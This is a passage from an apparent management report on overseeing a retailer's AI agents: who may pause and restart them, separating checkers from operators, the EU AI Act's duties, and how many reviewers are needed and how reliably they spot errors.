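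With equal weights, the CIO wins by a point. Doubling the weight of independence puts the risk chief first, and doubling the weight of knowledge of the work puts the operating chief first. If independence has weight *w* and everything else has weight 1, the risk chief scores 11 + 5*w* and the CIO 15 + 2*w*, so the risk chief leads once *w* passes 4/3. An executive who thinks independence matters 1.5 times as much as each other criterion is therefore in effect choosing the risk chief, perhaps without realising it.

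The scores are as debatable as the weights, so a one-point lead in a table like this is no reason to appoint anyone. For example, someone persuaded by ITWeb's account of how much CIOs already do might give the CIO 3 for time instead of 4, and all three candidates would then tie at 16.

Adding up the scores also lets a strength cancel out an unrelated weakness. The CIO's 5 for technical reach offsets her 2 for independence, but good engineers won't make her more willing to pause a project that her bonus depends on. Candidates can influence the result too, so the retailer should agree the weights before anyone sees a score, and the candidates shouldn't score themselves.

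The table is more useful as a list of what each candidate lacks, because the company can supply some of it. The chief executive can grant the holder power to stop agents by letter, IT can lend engineers, and a deputy can free up time. If the retailer leaves out technical reach, which is probably the easiest to lend, the CIO falls from first place to last, with 12 points against 14 for each of the others. Independence and knowledge of the work are harder to supply. Removing the agents' results from the operating chief's bonus would make him more independent, but he would still have a queue of customers to deal with.

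So the retailer mostly has to choose between those two qualities. Its returns manager and the three agent owners already know the work and can stop their own agents. They need a central authority when a department refuses to stop or two departments disagree, and in those cases independence matters more than further expertise in returns. That favours the risk chief, provided she has the chief executive's written backing and engineers who will act on her order. The CIO would still run the control plane, so the power to halt agents would also be separate from the job of running them. The operating chief would be the better choice if the retailer's managers had only just begun to supervise agents and most faults stayed inside one department.

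### A small firm, a bank and a group of subsidiaries

In a shop with twelve employees and four agents, the owner should hold central authority, and a scoring table isn't worth the time. Independence matters much less here because she bears the losses from a bad agent as well as the profits from a good one. She has limited time and technical control. She can buy advice on AI by the hour, but an outside contractor often set up the agents and has the only administrator's password. She therefore needs to be able to cut the agents off herself, and someone else needs to be able to do it when she is on holiday.

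Independence matters more in a bank. ITWeb lists fraud detection, credit scoring, loan approval and pricing among the things AI already does in financial services, and warns that an ungoverned credit model can reject a customer without a defensible reason. A mistaken refund is unlikely to harm a customer, but a wrongly refused mortgage does, and the customer may never find out why it was refused. A bank's risk staff usually review its credit models already, so its risk chief would probably also score better than the retailer's on knowledge and the power to stop agents. Computer Weekly's *The unstoppable rise of the Chief AI Officer* says chief AI officers are becoming more common in financial services and other regulated industries, partly to meet governance obligations. A bank that appoints one for that purpose should not give that person sales or adoption targets, because they would create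 the same conflict of interest that the operating chief has.

Suppose the retailer belongs to a group that also owns a parcel company and an insurer. Each subsidiary has its own directors, and possibly its own regulator, so one person at the parent company can't sensibly decide everything. The US government has a similar problem with its agencies. OMB, the White House budget office, requires each agency to name its own chief AI officer and chairs a council that coordinates AI across them. A group could similarly give one person central authority in each subsidiary and have the parent set a short list of minimum rules.

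The parent company also needs the power to cut off any agent that uses systems the subsidiaries share. If the parcel company's agent marks thousands of deliveries as damaged and the retailer's agent pays refunds for them, neither subsidiary's holder of central authority can stop both agents. The group CIO is a natural choice to have this cut-off power if her staff run the shared systems. She would need it only for those systems, so her lack of independence would do less harm than it would inside one subsidiary.

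### Putting the terms in writing

Whoever gets the authority needs written terms, signed by the chief executive and sent to every head of department. The terms should first set out the holder's powers. The retailer's risk chief should be able to pause any agent for any reason without asking first, see the records of all three departments, ban an action across the company and refuse an agent its login. She shouldn't be able to raise finance's £250 limit or launch agents of her own. Only the chief executive should be able to overrule her, and only in writing.

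Some pauses should be mandatory. US agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't meet a set of minimum requirements, according to the law firm Hunton. A mandatory pause also protects the person who orders it. If the terms require the risk chief to pause refunds when more than, say, 8% of a day's checked sample carries a wrong code, the operating chief can dispute the rule but has little reason to question her motives. One practitioner quoted by Senior Executive wants a CAIO to set "kill criteria", which apply much the same idea to whole projects.

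The terms should also state who may accept a known risk. OMB requires each agency's policies to let the agency head delegate that responsibility, so that officials can act quickly. The returns manager might be allowed to keep an agent running with a fault that costs up to £500 a day, while the risk chief decides on anything larger.

OMB tells agencies to allocate "appropriate resources", which is too vague for a company where every department wants the same money. The retailer's terms should specify a sum of money and a number of engineers' hours a week. They should also specify who pays for the clerks who issue refunds while the agents are paused. The head of customer service will resist every pause if that department has to pay, and the risk chief will hesitate to order one if the money comes from her budget. Paying from a reserve held by the chief executive avoids both problems.

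Like the returns manager, the risk chief needs a deputy with equal powers and a phone line staffed at weekends. Federal rules included in documents from the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, give agencies 30 days to report a change of chief AI officer. The retailer should announce a change of risk chief the same day, because its agents could pay out a great deal in 30 days.

Fortune (2025) found that CAIOs disagree about whom they should report to, with answers including the chief executive, the CIO and the CTO. IBM says a significant number report to the chief executive or the board, and Wernicke thinks a CAIO must report to the chief executive. Someone with the power to pause agents shouldn't report to anyone whose agents they may have to stop. At the retailer, that leaves only the chief executive. The risk chief should also be able to go to the board if the chief executive overrules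 her, since he may have promised investors the savings.

Finally, the terms need a review date. In *When You Should (and Shouldn't) Have an AI Leader in the C-suite*, written for the executive search firm Russell Reynolds in 2024, Bajwa expected companies to need a CAIO only until everyone used AI without help. Stuart expects executives to keep competing over AI because the technology changes so fast. Both are reasons to review the arrangement, perhaps after six months and then once a year, or sooner if the number of agents doubles. The reviewers could start with the pauses the risk chief ordered and the ones she asked about but didn't get. An agent's authorisation should expire if nobody renews it, but the risk chief's authority should continue until the chief executive signs new terms, so that a postponed meeting doesn't leave 200 agents with nobody who can stop them all.

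## Keeping the people who check agents independent of those who run them

The retailer gave its risk chief the power to pause agents largely because neither her bonus nor her reputation depends on keeping them running. But one independent executive isn't enough, because a conflict of interest can also affect the people who approve new agents, test them and decide when a paused one may restart.

Suppose the CIO, whose bonus depends partly on the number of agents in use, also decided whether each one was safe to launch. A new version of the customer service agent picks the wrong reason code in 5% of test cases. She could approve it without lying, by deciding that clerks made about as many mistakes, that the test cases were unusually hard, or that her engineers can fix the fault after Christmas. Any of these might be true, but her bonus gives her a reason to believe them, and the purchasing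 department will have to deal with the manufacturer.

Some survey evidence is consistent with this. Grant Thornton's *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters*, based on a 2026 survey of 950 executives, reports that 47% of CIOs and CTOs were very confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, compared with 30% of finance chiefs. It also reports that 75% of CIOs were very confident that they could implement AI across the company, compared with only 36% of technology staff. The second gap is more telling because CIOs and their staff see the same systems.

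But the report doesn't link these answers to anyone's pay, and a CIO may be more confident because she knows about plans that her staff don't. Operating chiefs also have a stake in AI, yet only 11% of them said their company had fully implemented its AI strategy, compared with 26% of the operations function as a whole. Grant Thornton also sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if readers worry about such gaps. The case for independence rests mainly on the incentives, which a company can see in its own bonus scheme.

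### The three lines model

Financial firms have a standard way of separating these roles, known as the "three lines of defence". Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted it, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* by Protecht, which sells risk management software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, spread its own version worldwide from 2013, dropped "defence" from the name in 2020 and published another revision in July 2026. Protecht and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, both report that the core structure stayed the same.

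ICAEW's *Unpicking the three lines* describes a first line that performs the activities, a second that sets standards and monitors whether people follow them, and a third that independently assesses the result. At the retailer, the returns manager and the three agent owners are the first line. They run refunds and own the associated risks. The risk chief's staff are the second line. They test workflows and challenge the managers' decisions. Internal auditors are the third line. They might pick ten past pauses and check whether the agents really stopped.

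The lines are roles rather than departments, and the IIA accepts that one team, or even one person, may have both first-line and second-line roles. It also says that risk staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their work is part of managing the company. Internal auditors must be independent of management, so they can't make management decisions.

This affects who may pause an agent. Halting refunds is a management decision, so the risk chief can make it, but if the head of internal audit did, he would later have to audit his own decision. Protecht suggests a stricter rule, under which the first line makes decisions and the second only improves them. That may suit slower decisions, such as next year's budget, but advice won't stop an agent that is paying 40 false refunds an hour. The risk chief needs the authority to stop an agent, while the returns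 manager still decides how refunds work.

Grant Thornton says that companies with revenue below roughly $2 billion often have no risk chief in the senior team. These companies could give the power to their senior lawyer instead, provided that she has no targets for agents. This would be simpler than giving it to the head of internal audit, who is already independent and would stay free to check how she uses it. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page says that safeguards must be in place when an audit chief takes on second-line work, and Protecht doubts that safeguards resolve every worry about people reviewing themselves.

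### The centre as operator or overseer

A command centre can belong to either of the first two lines. It is an operator if it builds and runs the agents, in which case somebody outside it has to challenge its work. It is an overseer if business units run their own agents and the centre sets standards, tests workflows and pauses agents that fail.

| Decision | Centre as operator, under the CIO | Centre as overseer, under the risk chief |
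|---|---|---|
| Approve an agent for live use | The accountable lead accepts it from the centre; the risk chief must also consent if it could do serious harm | The accountable lead approves it; the centre must also consent if it could do serious harm |
| Challenge its design and results | A small team under the risk chief, outside the centre | The centre |
| Pause it | The lead, the centre or the risk chief | The lead or the centre |
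| Restart it | The centre repairs it; the lead and the risk chief agree to the restart | The lead has it repaired and asks for a restart; the centre agrees |
| Audit all of this | Internal audit | Internal audit |

An operator centre has the better engineers, and its staff will often find a fault first. But it also judges agents it built, which is the CIO's conflict of interest on a larger scale. Unless the company sets up a team to challenge the centre, only the auditors will check its work independently, and they may not look at refunds until the following year.

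A centre set up to oversee work can gradually start doing that work itself. banking.vision's *The Three Lines Model* (2026) describes a medium-sized institution where departments were unsure how to report new environmental and social data. The compliance staff wrote the guidelines, defined the checks, and then began checking individual records themselves. The departments came to rely on these approvals and no longer felt fully responsible for the data. The institution solved the problem by giving the checks back to the departments and having compliance sample them. The article gives no error rates from before or after this change, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

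The same thing could easily happen with refunds. If the risk chief's staff read every damage claim before the finance agent paid it, the team leader in customer service would soon stop reading any. The risk chief's staff should instead read a sample of claims and send the errors back to her.

The retailer's centre combines elements of each design. The CIO runs the control plane, while the risk chief is responsible for the workflow tests and has the power to pause. Both groups can sit in the same room as long as they have different bosses. The risk chief's staff also need to read the agents' logs directly, because if they rely on extracts from the CIO's engineers, the engineers choose what they see.

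### Pausing and restarting

Pausing an agent takes much less knowledge than restarting it. Someone who notices 40 refunds an hour with the same reason code knows enough to stop the agent, even if she can't explain the fault. Before it restarts, somebody has to find out what went wrong, whether the repair worked and what happened to the supplier claims already filed.

A premature restart also does more harm than an unnecessary pause. An unnecessary pause costs the retailer some clerks' wages and delays some refunds, whereas a premature restart repeats the original harm and may discourage the clerk who raised the alarm from doing so again. These differences justify the retailer's rule that either side may pause an agent but both must agree to a restart.

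If the operating chief decided alone while facing a queue of angry customers, he would probably restart the agent too soon. The risk chief might wait too long, because few people will blame her for slow refunds and she may not want to admit that the pause was a mistake. The returns manager should therefore request the restart and supply the evidence, and the risk chief should approve or refuse it.

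If she refuses, she should say what the agent has to achieve, such as no more than 10 wrong codes in 500 past messages, and leave the repair to the returns manager and the engineer, because she would be judging her own work if she wrote the new instructions. The restart can also be partial. The agent might handle damage refunds up to £50 for a day while staff check the first hundred, then return to the £250 limit if those are right.

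If two people must agree before an agent restarts, it can sit idle for weeks while they argue. The retailer could give the risk chief two working days to accept the evidence or list what is missing, after which the returns manager may appeal to the chief executive. For harmless stops, such as a ten-minute outage in the payment system, the two can agree in advance that the agent may restart without a meeting. Otherwise staff will stop pausing agents because they expect a week of paperwork each time.

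### Two precedents from finance

US bank regulators call the kind of checking the retailer needs "effective challenge". The term became familiar through their 2011 guidance on the risk of relying on faulty models, such as those that score borrowers. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the 2011 guidance among the documents the regulators rescinded on 17 April 2026.

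The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea of effective challenge. This means critically analysing a model's risks and bringing about changes, from the model's development to its daily use. The people who do it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

It's easy to find somebody with two of expertise, independence and standing, but harder to find somebody with all three. An outside consultant may have expertise and independence, but the operating chief can ignore her report. The CIO has expertise and standing but isn't independent. The risk chief is independent, and the chief executive's letter gives her standing, but she doesn't know much about returns or software. So she has to borrow experts, preferably a returns specialist from a part of the business that doesn't use the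 refund agents and an engineer who didn't build them.

The guidance is a limited precedent for agents. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It says banks should work out suitable controls for those themselves. Companies can reasonably borrow its ideas for agents, but a supplier's claim that its agents comply with it means very little.

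According to the guidance, the quality of a model's validation also depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank arranges its risk department. A careful reviewer who works alongside the builders is certainly better than a separate team that approves whatever it receives. But that reviewer may have to work for the builders next year, and a separate reporting line makes it safer for the reviewer to examine their work carefully.

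Britain's Senior Managers Regime covers who answers for a problem, not who looks for it. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators approve a firm's most senior managers, and each has a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime in 2025, so the details may have changed.

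The regime doesn't cover a shop's refunds, but the retailer could copy its written statements and its test of reasonable steps. Comparing the statements would show if nobody had taken on, say, supplier claims. The test would protect a returns manager who asked for a pause and was refused. But managers may start collecting paperwork to protect themselves, which would leave them less time to look at refunds.

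The retailer needs both ideas and should keep them separate. The returns manager is accountable for refunds, and the risk chief for how well she challenged them. If the risk chief were also accountable for how quickly customers got their money, she would have the same reasons as the operating chief to keep the agents running.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the US guidance, is binding. Its rules on human oversight apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not they are agents. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) summarises this as oversight by people who can genuinely interpret, intervene and override.

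The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

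A clerk with 400 approvals a day and no power to change anything would fail that test. But Article 26 doesn't require the overseer to be independent of the people who gain from the system, and it leaves companies free to organise their own staff. It also makes suspension compulsory without specifying who may end it. A company could comply by giving oversight to a well-trained manager whose bonus depends on the number of agents, so companies still need the separation described above.

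The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, the date Telukunta and colleagues still give, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems tied to products that already have their own EU safety rules. If a private company's system is already in use when the duties begin, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Agents change often, so a company would be unwise to rely on that exemption for long.

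Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the stand-alone fields. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The retailer's refund and purchasing agents don't fall into any of these fields. An agent that sorts job applications for a shop in Dublin probably would, as would one that decides which customers there can pay by instalments.

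Being part of a regulated product doesn't by itself make a system high-risk either. Under the July amendment, a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system that only assists users, automates tasks or makes a service more efficient doesn't count. Most of the retailer's 200 agents, including the ones that billed a manufacturer for a working coffee machine, are therefore likely to fall outside these duties.

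### Whether independent review is too slow

People often object that independent review slows everything down, and most of the AI leaders in IBM's November study said governance delays action. If one independent reviewer spent five days on each of the retailer's 200 agents, the work would take 1,000 working days, or more than four years. By then, suppliers would have replaced the models behind most of the agents, and the reviews would be out of date.

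The Federal Reserve's guidance avoids this by adjusting the effort to a model's "materiality", which combines how much depends on the model with what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it has become important. If the retailer puts 140 agents in that group, gives 45 a one-day review and keeps the five-day review for the 15 that could do the most harm, the total falls to 120 days.

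The saving depends on sorting the agents correctly. A department that wants to launch quickly has a reason to call its agent harmless, so the risk chief's staff should do the sorting. They should also sort whole workflows, because 400 refunds a day at up to £250 each put up to £100,000 at risk daily, excluding the supplier claims. Under the guidance, banks should similarly consider how models interact and whether one faulty assumption could affect several at once.

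A five-day review disrupts a project far less if it runs alongside two months of development than if it starts the day before launch. Bain recommends involving risk staff early to set minimum requirements and observe the work, rather than bringing them in at the end with a veto. It also says that the companies advancing fastest place a risk specialist in each priority team, though it gives no figures to support this.

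The drawback of early involvement is that someone who has spent two months helping a team may find it hard to reject what the team built. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, also warns that in-between roles such as a "line 1.5" can dilute responsibility. The retailer can get both early help and an independent check by treating the specialist who helps the team prepare as a member of the business unit, and leaving the final test to someone who took no part in the design.

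If the retailer can't wait, the bank guidance offers a sensible compromise. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but in an urgent case a bank may start earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and restricts or closely monitors its use. A refund agent needed for December could start with a £50 limit and a daily total of £2,000 while the review continues. The objection is strongest for harmless agents, where a missed fault costs less than the review, and weak for an agent that pays out money all day or decides who gets a job interview.

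### What the board should know, and when

The board doesn't run agents, but under the IIA's model it decides how much risk the company accepts and oversees how management handles it. Bain adds that the chief executive and the board should keep discussing that level of risk instead of approving it once. To do so, directors need information that doesn't all come from people who want the agents to succeed. The IIA therefore has the head of internal audit report primarily to the board and meet it without management present, and it allows the head of risk to have a direct line to the board too.

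A two-page quarterly report would probably be enough for the retailer's directors. It should include the number of agents that could do serious harm, any agents without an accountable lead, overdue reviews, money lost to faults and every pause. It should also list requests for a pause that weren't granted, which are easy to leave out because nothing visibly happened. If the report showed only the number of agents launched and hours saved, the directors would see only the figures used to promote the programme.

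Some problems need to be reported before the quarterly meeting. Telukunta and colleagues describe an idea from Stafford Beer, who applied the theory of control systems to management, for an alarm that goes straight to the person with authority so that no one in between can soften it. The retailer could set one up with a short list of events that would trigger it. The times and amounts in the list are only suggestions.

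| Event | When the board hears |
|---|---|
| The chief executive overrules a pause | The same day |
| The company has to report a serious incident to an authority | The same day |
| Losses from one fault pass £50,000 | Within two days |
| A fault returns after a restart | Within a week |
| Ordinary pauses, refused requests and overdue reviews | In the quarterly report |

The list should stay short, because directors who receive a message about every paused agent will soon stop opening them. The messages should also go automatically to the director who chairs the audit committee. The risk chief can already go to the board if the chief executive overrules her, but doing so means complaining about the person who appointed her. If the control plane sends the notice whenever someone reverses one of her pauses, she doesn't have to decide whether a disagreement is worth risking her job.

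## Staffing the centre and deciding when humans step in

The risk chief can pause any agent, but the retailer needs other people on duty to notice when one needs pausing, for example on a Saturday. The 200 agents do far more than any staff could read, so the retailer also has to decide which actions staff check in advance, which they check afterwards and which they leave unchecked.

### Who is on duty

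*Operating Model*, a set of slides on "mission control" for AI, lists five roles as a minimum: operator, reviewer, owner, risk or compliance officer, and incident lead. The slides don't define the roles, but at the retailer they could work like this.

| Role | Job | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watches the alarms from all 200 agents, stops or restricts an agent, rings its owner | CIO |
| Reviewer | Decides the cases that agents escalate, such as a refund above £250 | The business unit that uses the agent |
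| Workflow owner | The accountable lead, who decides what agents must escalate and fixes the faults that reviewers keep finding | Operating chief, for refunds |
| Risk officer | Rechecks a sample of reviewers' decisions, pauses an agent if its owner won't, judges whether it may restart | Risk chief |
| Incident lead | Takes charge of a fault that crosses departments until it is over | Chief executive, for the length of the incident |

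Suppose that one Saturday the share of refunds coded as damage jumps from 6% to 20%. The operator gets an alarm, pauses the agent handling refunds and calls the returns manager. A reviewer reads ten of the customers' messages and finds that most are about late parcels rather than damage. By then the purchasing agent has filed claims with three manufacturers, so the operator calls the incident lead, who runs the repair without the risk officer's involvement. The incident lead has the claims withdrawn, assigns an engineer to find the cause and tells the shops what to say to customers.

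The incident lead shouldn't repair the fault, since someone absorbed in a log file may forget about the manufacturers. In a smaller company, the operator and the reviewer could be the same person, but the owner and the risk officer should be different people.

Staffing one operator's desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which means at least five people. A retailer that can't afford that many could have its agents hold refunds overnight and pay them in the morning.

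The operator can't follow the agents' work as it happens. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people directing several coding agents at once ran an average of 3.25 with a tool designed to help them, and about one fewer without it. At 3.25 agents each, the retailer would need 62 operators at a time. Most of the participants had little experience of running agents in parallel, and directing an agent takes more attention than guarding it, so the retailer may need fewer operators. But the number would have to be far lower before one person could manage without alarms.

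### Before, afterwards or on an alarm

A person can approve an action before the agent carries it out, review a sample of completed actions, or intervene when an alarm goes off.

Approval in advance suits actions that are expensive, hard to undo and fairly rare. A three-minute check costs about £1 if the reviewer earns £20 an hour. If reviewers spot 80% of errors and a wrong refund loses £180, the check pays for itself once more than about 0.7% of refunds are wrong. For an email where a mistake costs £2, more than 60% of the emails would have to be wrong. These figures exclude delays to customers, which count against approval in both cases.

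Human reviewers can be given the option to change an agent's proposed action as well as approve or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of check in Amazon's software for building agents: one asks a person to confirm the proposed action, and the other hands control back to the person, who can change the details or add information. With the second kind, a reviewer at the retailer could reduce a £300 refund to £120 instead of refusing it and leaving the customer to start again.

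Requiring approval for everything that looks remotely risky makes each approval less effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. According to the Singapore Consensus, the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic regard this as a core weakness, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately. Telukunta and colleagues would make agents wait for approval only where the consequences are serious.

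Reviewing samples afterwards suits actions that are numerous, similar and easy to reverse, such as answers about delivery dates. The reviewer looks for patterns to fix rather than trying to correct every case. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 software developers, participants gave agents fairly small jobs, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company, and longer jobs may be harder to review afterwards.

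The retailer can sometimes make an action easier to reverse by delaying it. If the purchasing agent sends its supplier claims at the end of the day instead of immediately, a reviewer can read a sample first and hold the whole batch if necessary. This delay is unlikely to inconvenience anyone outside the company.

Alarms suit faults that develop quickly and change something the software can count, such as refunds per hour. They are much worse at finding faults that were there from the start. If the customer service agent has always miscoded 5% of refunds, that rate looks normal. *Operating Model* suggests escalating on uncertainty, unfamiliar cases, gradual changes, complaints and anomalies, and letting an agent "pause when unsure". These are all useful, but the agent that refunded the coffee machine gave no sign of being unsure.

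As people gain experience with agents, they seem to move from approving each action towards stepping in when something looks wrong. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. These users may have learned what to look for. However, the measurements don't show that users interrupt at the right moments, and Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells agents.

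The retailer could use all three for refunds. A reviewer approves any refund over £250 in advance, the returns manager reads a sample of the smaller ones, and an alarm goes off if the day's refunds for damaged goods pass a set total.

### How many reviewers 200 agents need

Suppose each of the 200 agents takes 500 actions a day, such as looking up an order, choosing a reason code or sending a payment. That makes 100,000 actions a day. At an average of three minutes each, checking them all would take 5,000 hours. A person can do perhaps five hours of careful checking a day, so the retailer would need 1,000 reviewers.

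If the agents escalate 2% of their actions, reviewers have 2,000 cases to check each day. This takes 100 hours, which 20 reviewers can cover. Since the agents work seven days a week and the reviewers work five, the retailer has to employ at least 28 reviewers.

The 2% is invented and may be optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which one AI system needed people to review 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, and another needed 29.6%. At the retailer, those shares would take 392 and 296 reviewers. The test's tasks may have been much harder than refunds. But the two systems' accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so a buyer comparing accuracy alone would have missed a difference of 96 reviewers on duty, or about 134 salaries. It's worth asking a supplier how much review its agent needs to reach a given standard.

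Suppose 1,000 of the day's 100,000 actions are wrong. The 2,000 escalated cases include 600 of these errors, and reviewers catch 80% of them, or 480. The other 520 go undetected, 120 because reviewers missed them and 400 because they were never escalated.

If *E* is the number of errors, *c* the share that agents escalate and *d* the share of escalated errors that reviewers spot, then

errors that pass = *E* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

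Here that is 1,000 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 520. Raising *c* by one percentage point removes 8 errors a day, and raising *d* by one point removes 6. The retailer should therefore start by improving what the agents escalate, unless improving the reviewers is much cheaper. It usually isn't, as some invented but plausible changes illustrate.

| Change | Reviewers on duty | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
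| None | 20 | 520 |
| Escalate another 1,000 actions chosen at random | 30 | 517 |
| Give reviewers 4.5 minutes a case, so that they spot 90% | 30 | 460 |
| Improve the triggers, so that the 2,000 cases include 800 errors | 20 | 360 |
| Have the customer service agent ask whether the item works, which prevents 30 unescalated errors | 20 | 490 |

Escalating more actions at random would catch few errors because only about one in 245 of the unescalated actions is wrong. Better reviewers would help, but even perfect ones would leave 400 errors. Better triggers are the cheapest large improvement because they need some engineering but no extra reviewers. For instance, software could compare each "damaged" code with the customer's message and escalate the case if the message doesn't mention a fault. Reviewers now get 1,400 harmless cases a day, so the retailer would make room by dropping a trigger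 that mostly produces them.

Changing the agent's question takes even less work, perhaps an afternoon. Each wrong code also causes a wrong refund and a false claim, so preventing ten wrong codes a day prevents 30 errors. But the change fixes only one fault, and somebody has to find each fault first. One reviewer who reads 100 unescalated actions a day would find an error about every three days. Concentrating on expensive workflows and on cases where a customer or supplier has complained would be quicker.

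*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement for the American food aid programme. In the basic version, AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases. Whichever rate falls to 60%, reviewing only the flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to their target, because the result depends on the product of the two rates. If unflagged cases also get ordinary review, 24 or 25 jurisdictions reach the target. The simulation can't show that real reviewers would correct 80% of the flagged errors, but it does show the value of reviewing some unflagged cases.

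In December the retailer's calculation gets worse. If the agents take half as many actions again, 3,000 cases reach the same 20 reviewers, who now have two minutes for each. *Queue & AI* (2026) models what a sensible reviewer would do. If she thinks a case has probability *π* of being wrong, the best time to spend on it is

*r* = (1/*κ*) × ln(*κKπ*/*θ*)

where *K* is the cost of an error that gets through, *κ* is how quickly checking reveals errors, and *θ* is the cost of her time. If *κKπ* is smaller than *θ*, she shouldn't check the case at all. In the model, the chance that an error survives the check is *π* × e^(−*κr*), which comes to *θ*/(*κK*) once *r* has its best value. A backlog raises *θ* because every minute spent on one case delays the others. If *θ* doubles, the chance of a missed error doubles too, in every case that she still checks.

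This is a theoretical model, not a study of people, but it suggests that reviewers can miss more errors in December without being lazy or gullible, so a training course wouldn't help much. If the share they spot fell from 80% to 60%, 960 of the day's 1,500 errors would get through instead of 780. The retailer could hire temporary reviewers or give the agents less to do.

### How well reviewers spot errors

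Whether 80% is realistic depends a great deal on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants corrected 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules to spot.

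The retailer's mistaken refund is an error of that last kind, because a reviewer has to know that a dented box around a working machine doesn't count as damage. If reviewers spotted only 31% of the 600 escalated errors, 814 errors would pass instead of 520. The retailer's reviewers would know its rules better than people recruited online for a few minutes' work, so 31% is probably too low for them, but it is still a good reason not to assume 80%.

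Beck and colleagues also required some participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Extra effort therefore discourages all corrections, which is a problem if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. A refund screen where approving takes one click and rejecting requires a form would have this problem. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75p. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

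Participants treated later AI suggestions the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Three suggestions may be too few to shape anyone's opinion, so a new agent's good first month could still make reviewers careless.

A smaller experiment came closer to testing how people supervise an agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence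 at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants' confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, and the time they spent was a better one. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents didn't. This supports choosing reviewers who know about returns over people who are experienced with AI.

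People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. A visible failure may make people careful for only about one task, but this is the least certain of the results because it rests on so few cases.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. Taking a majority vote raised the miss rate, because each voter was slightly more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell. Adding a second and third reviewer therefore doesn't help if they all tend to make the same mistake.

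Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of an image-labelling app. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The app mixed in practice images with known answers and told users at once whether they had got those right. When 20% of the practice images showed cancerous cells, users missed around 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. When half of the practice images did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. Groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells when they voted yes or no, but about 9% when they gave probabilities, which were corrected for a shared tendency to guess too low.

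The retailer could adapt the practice-image method by adding known errors to each reviewer's queue and telling reviewers immediately whether they caught them. This matters most for the samples of unescalated actions, where a reviewer might otherwise see nothing wrong for days. If planted cases made up a tenth of the work, the retailer would need 22 reviewers instead of 20. The practice images showed cells, so the retailer would have to test whether the method also works on written messages about refunds.

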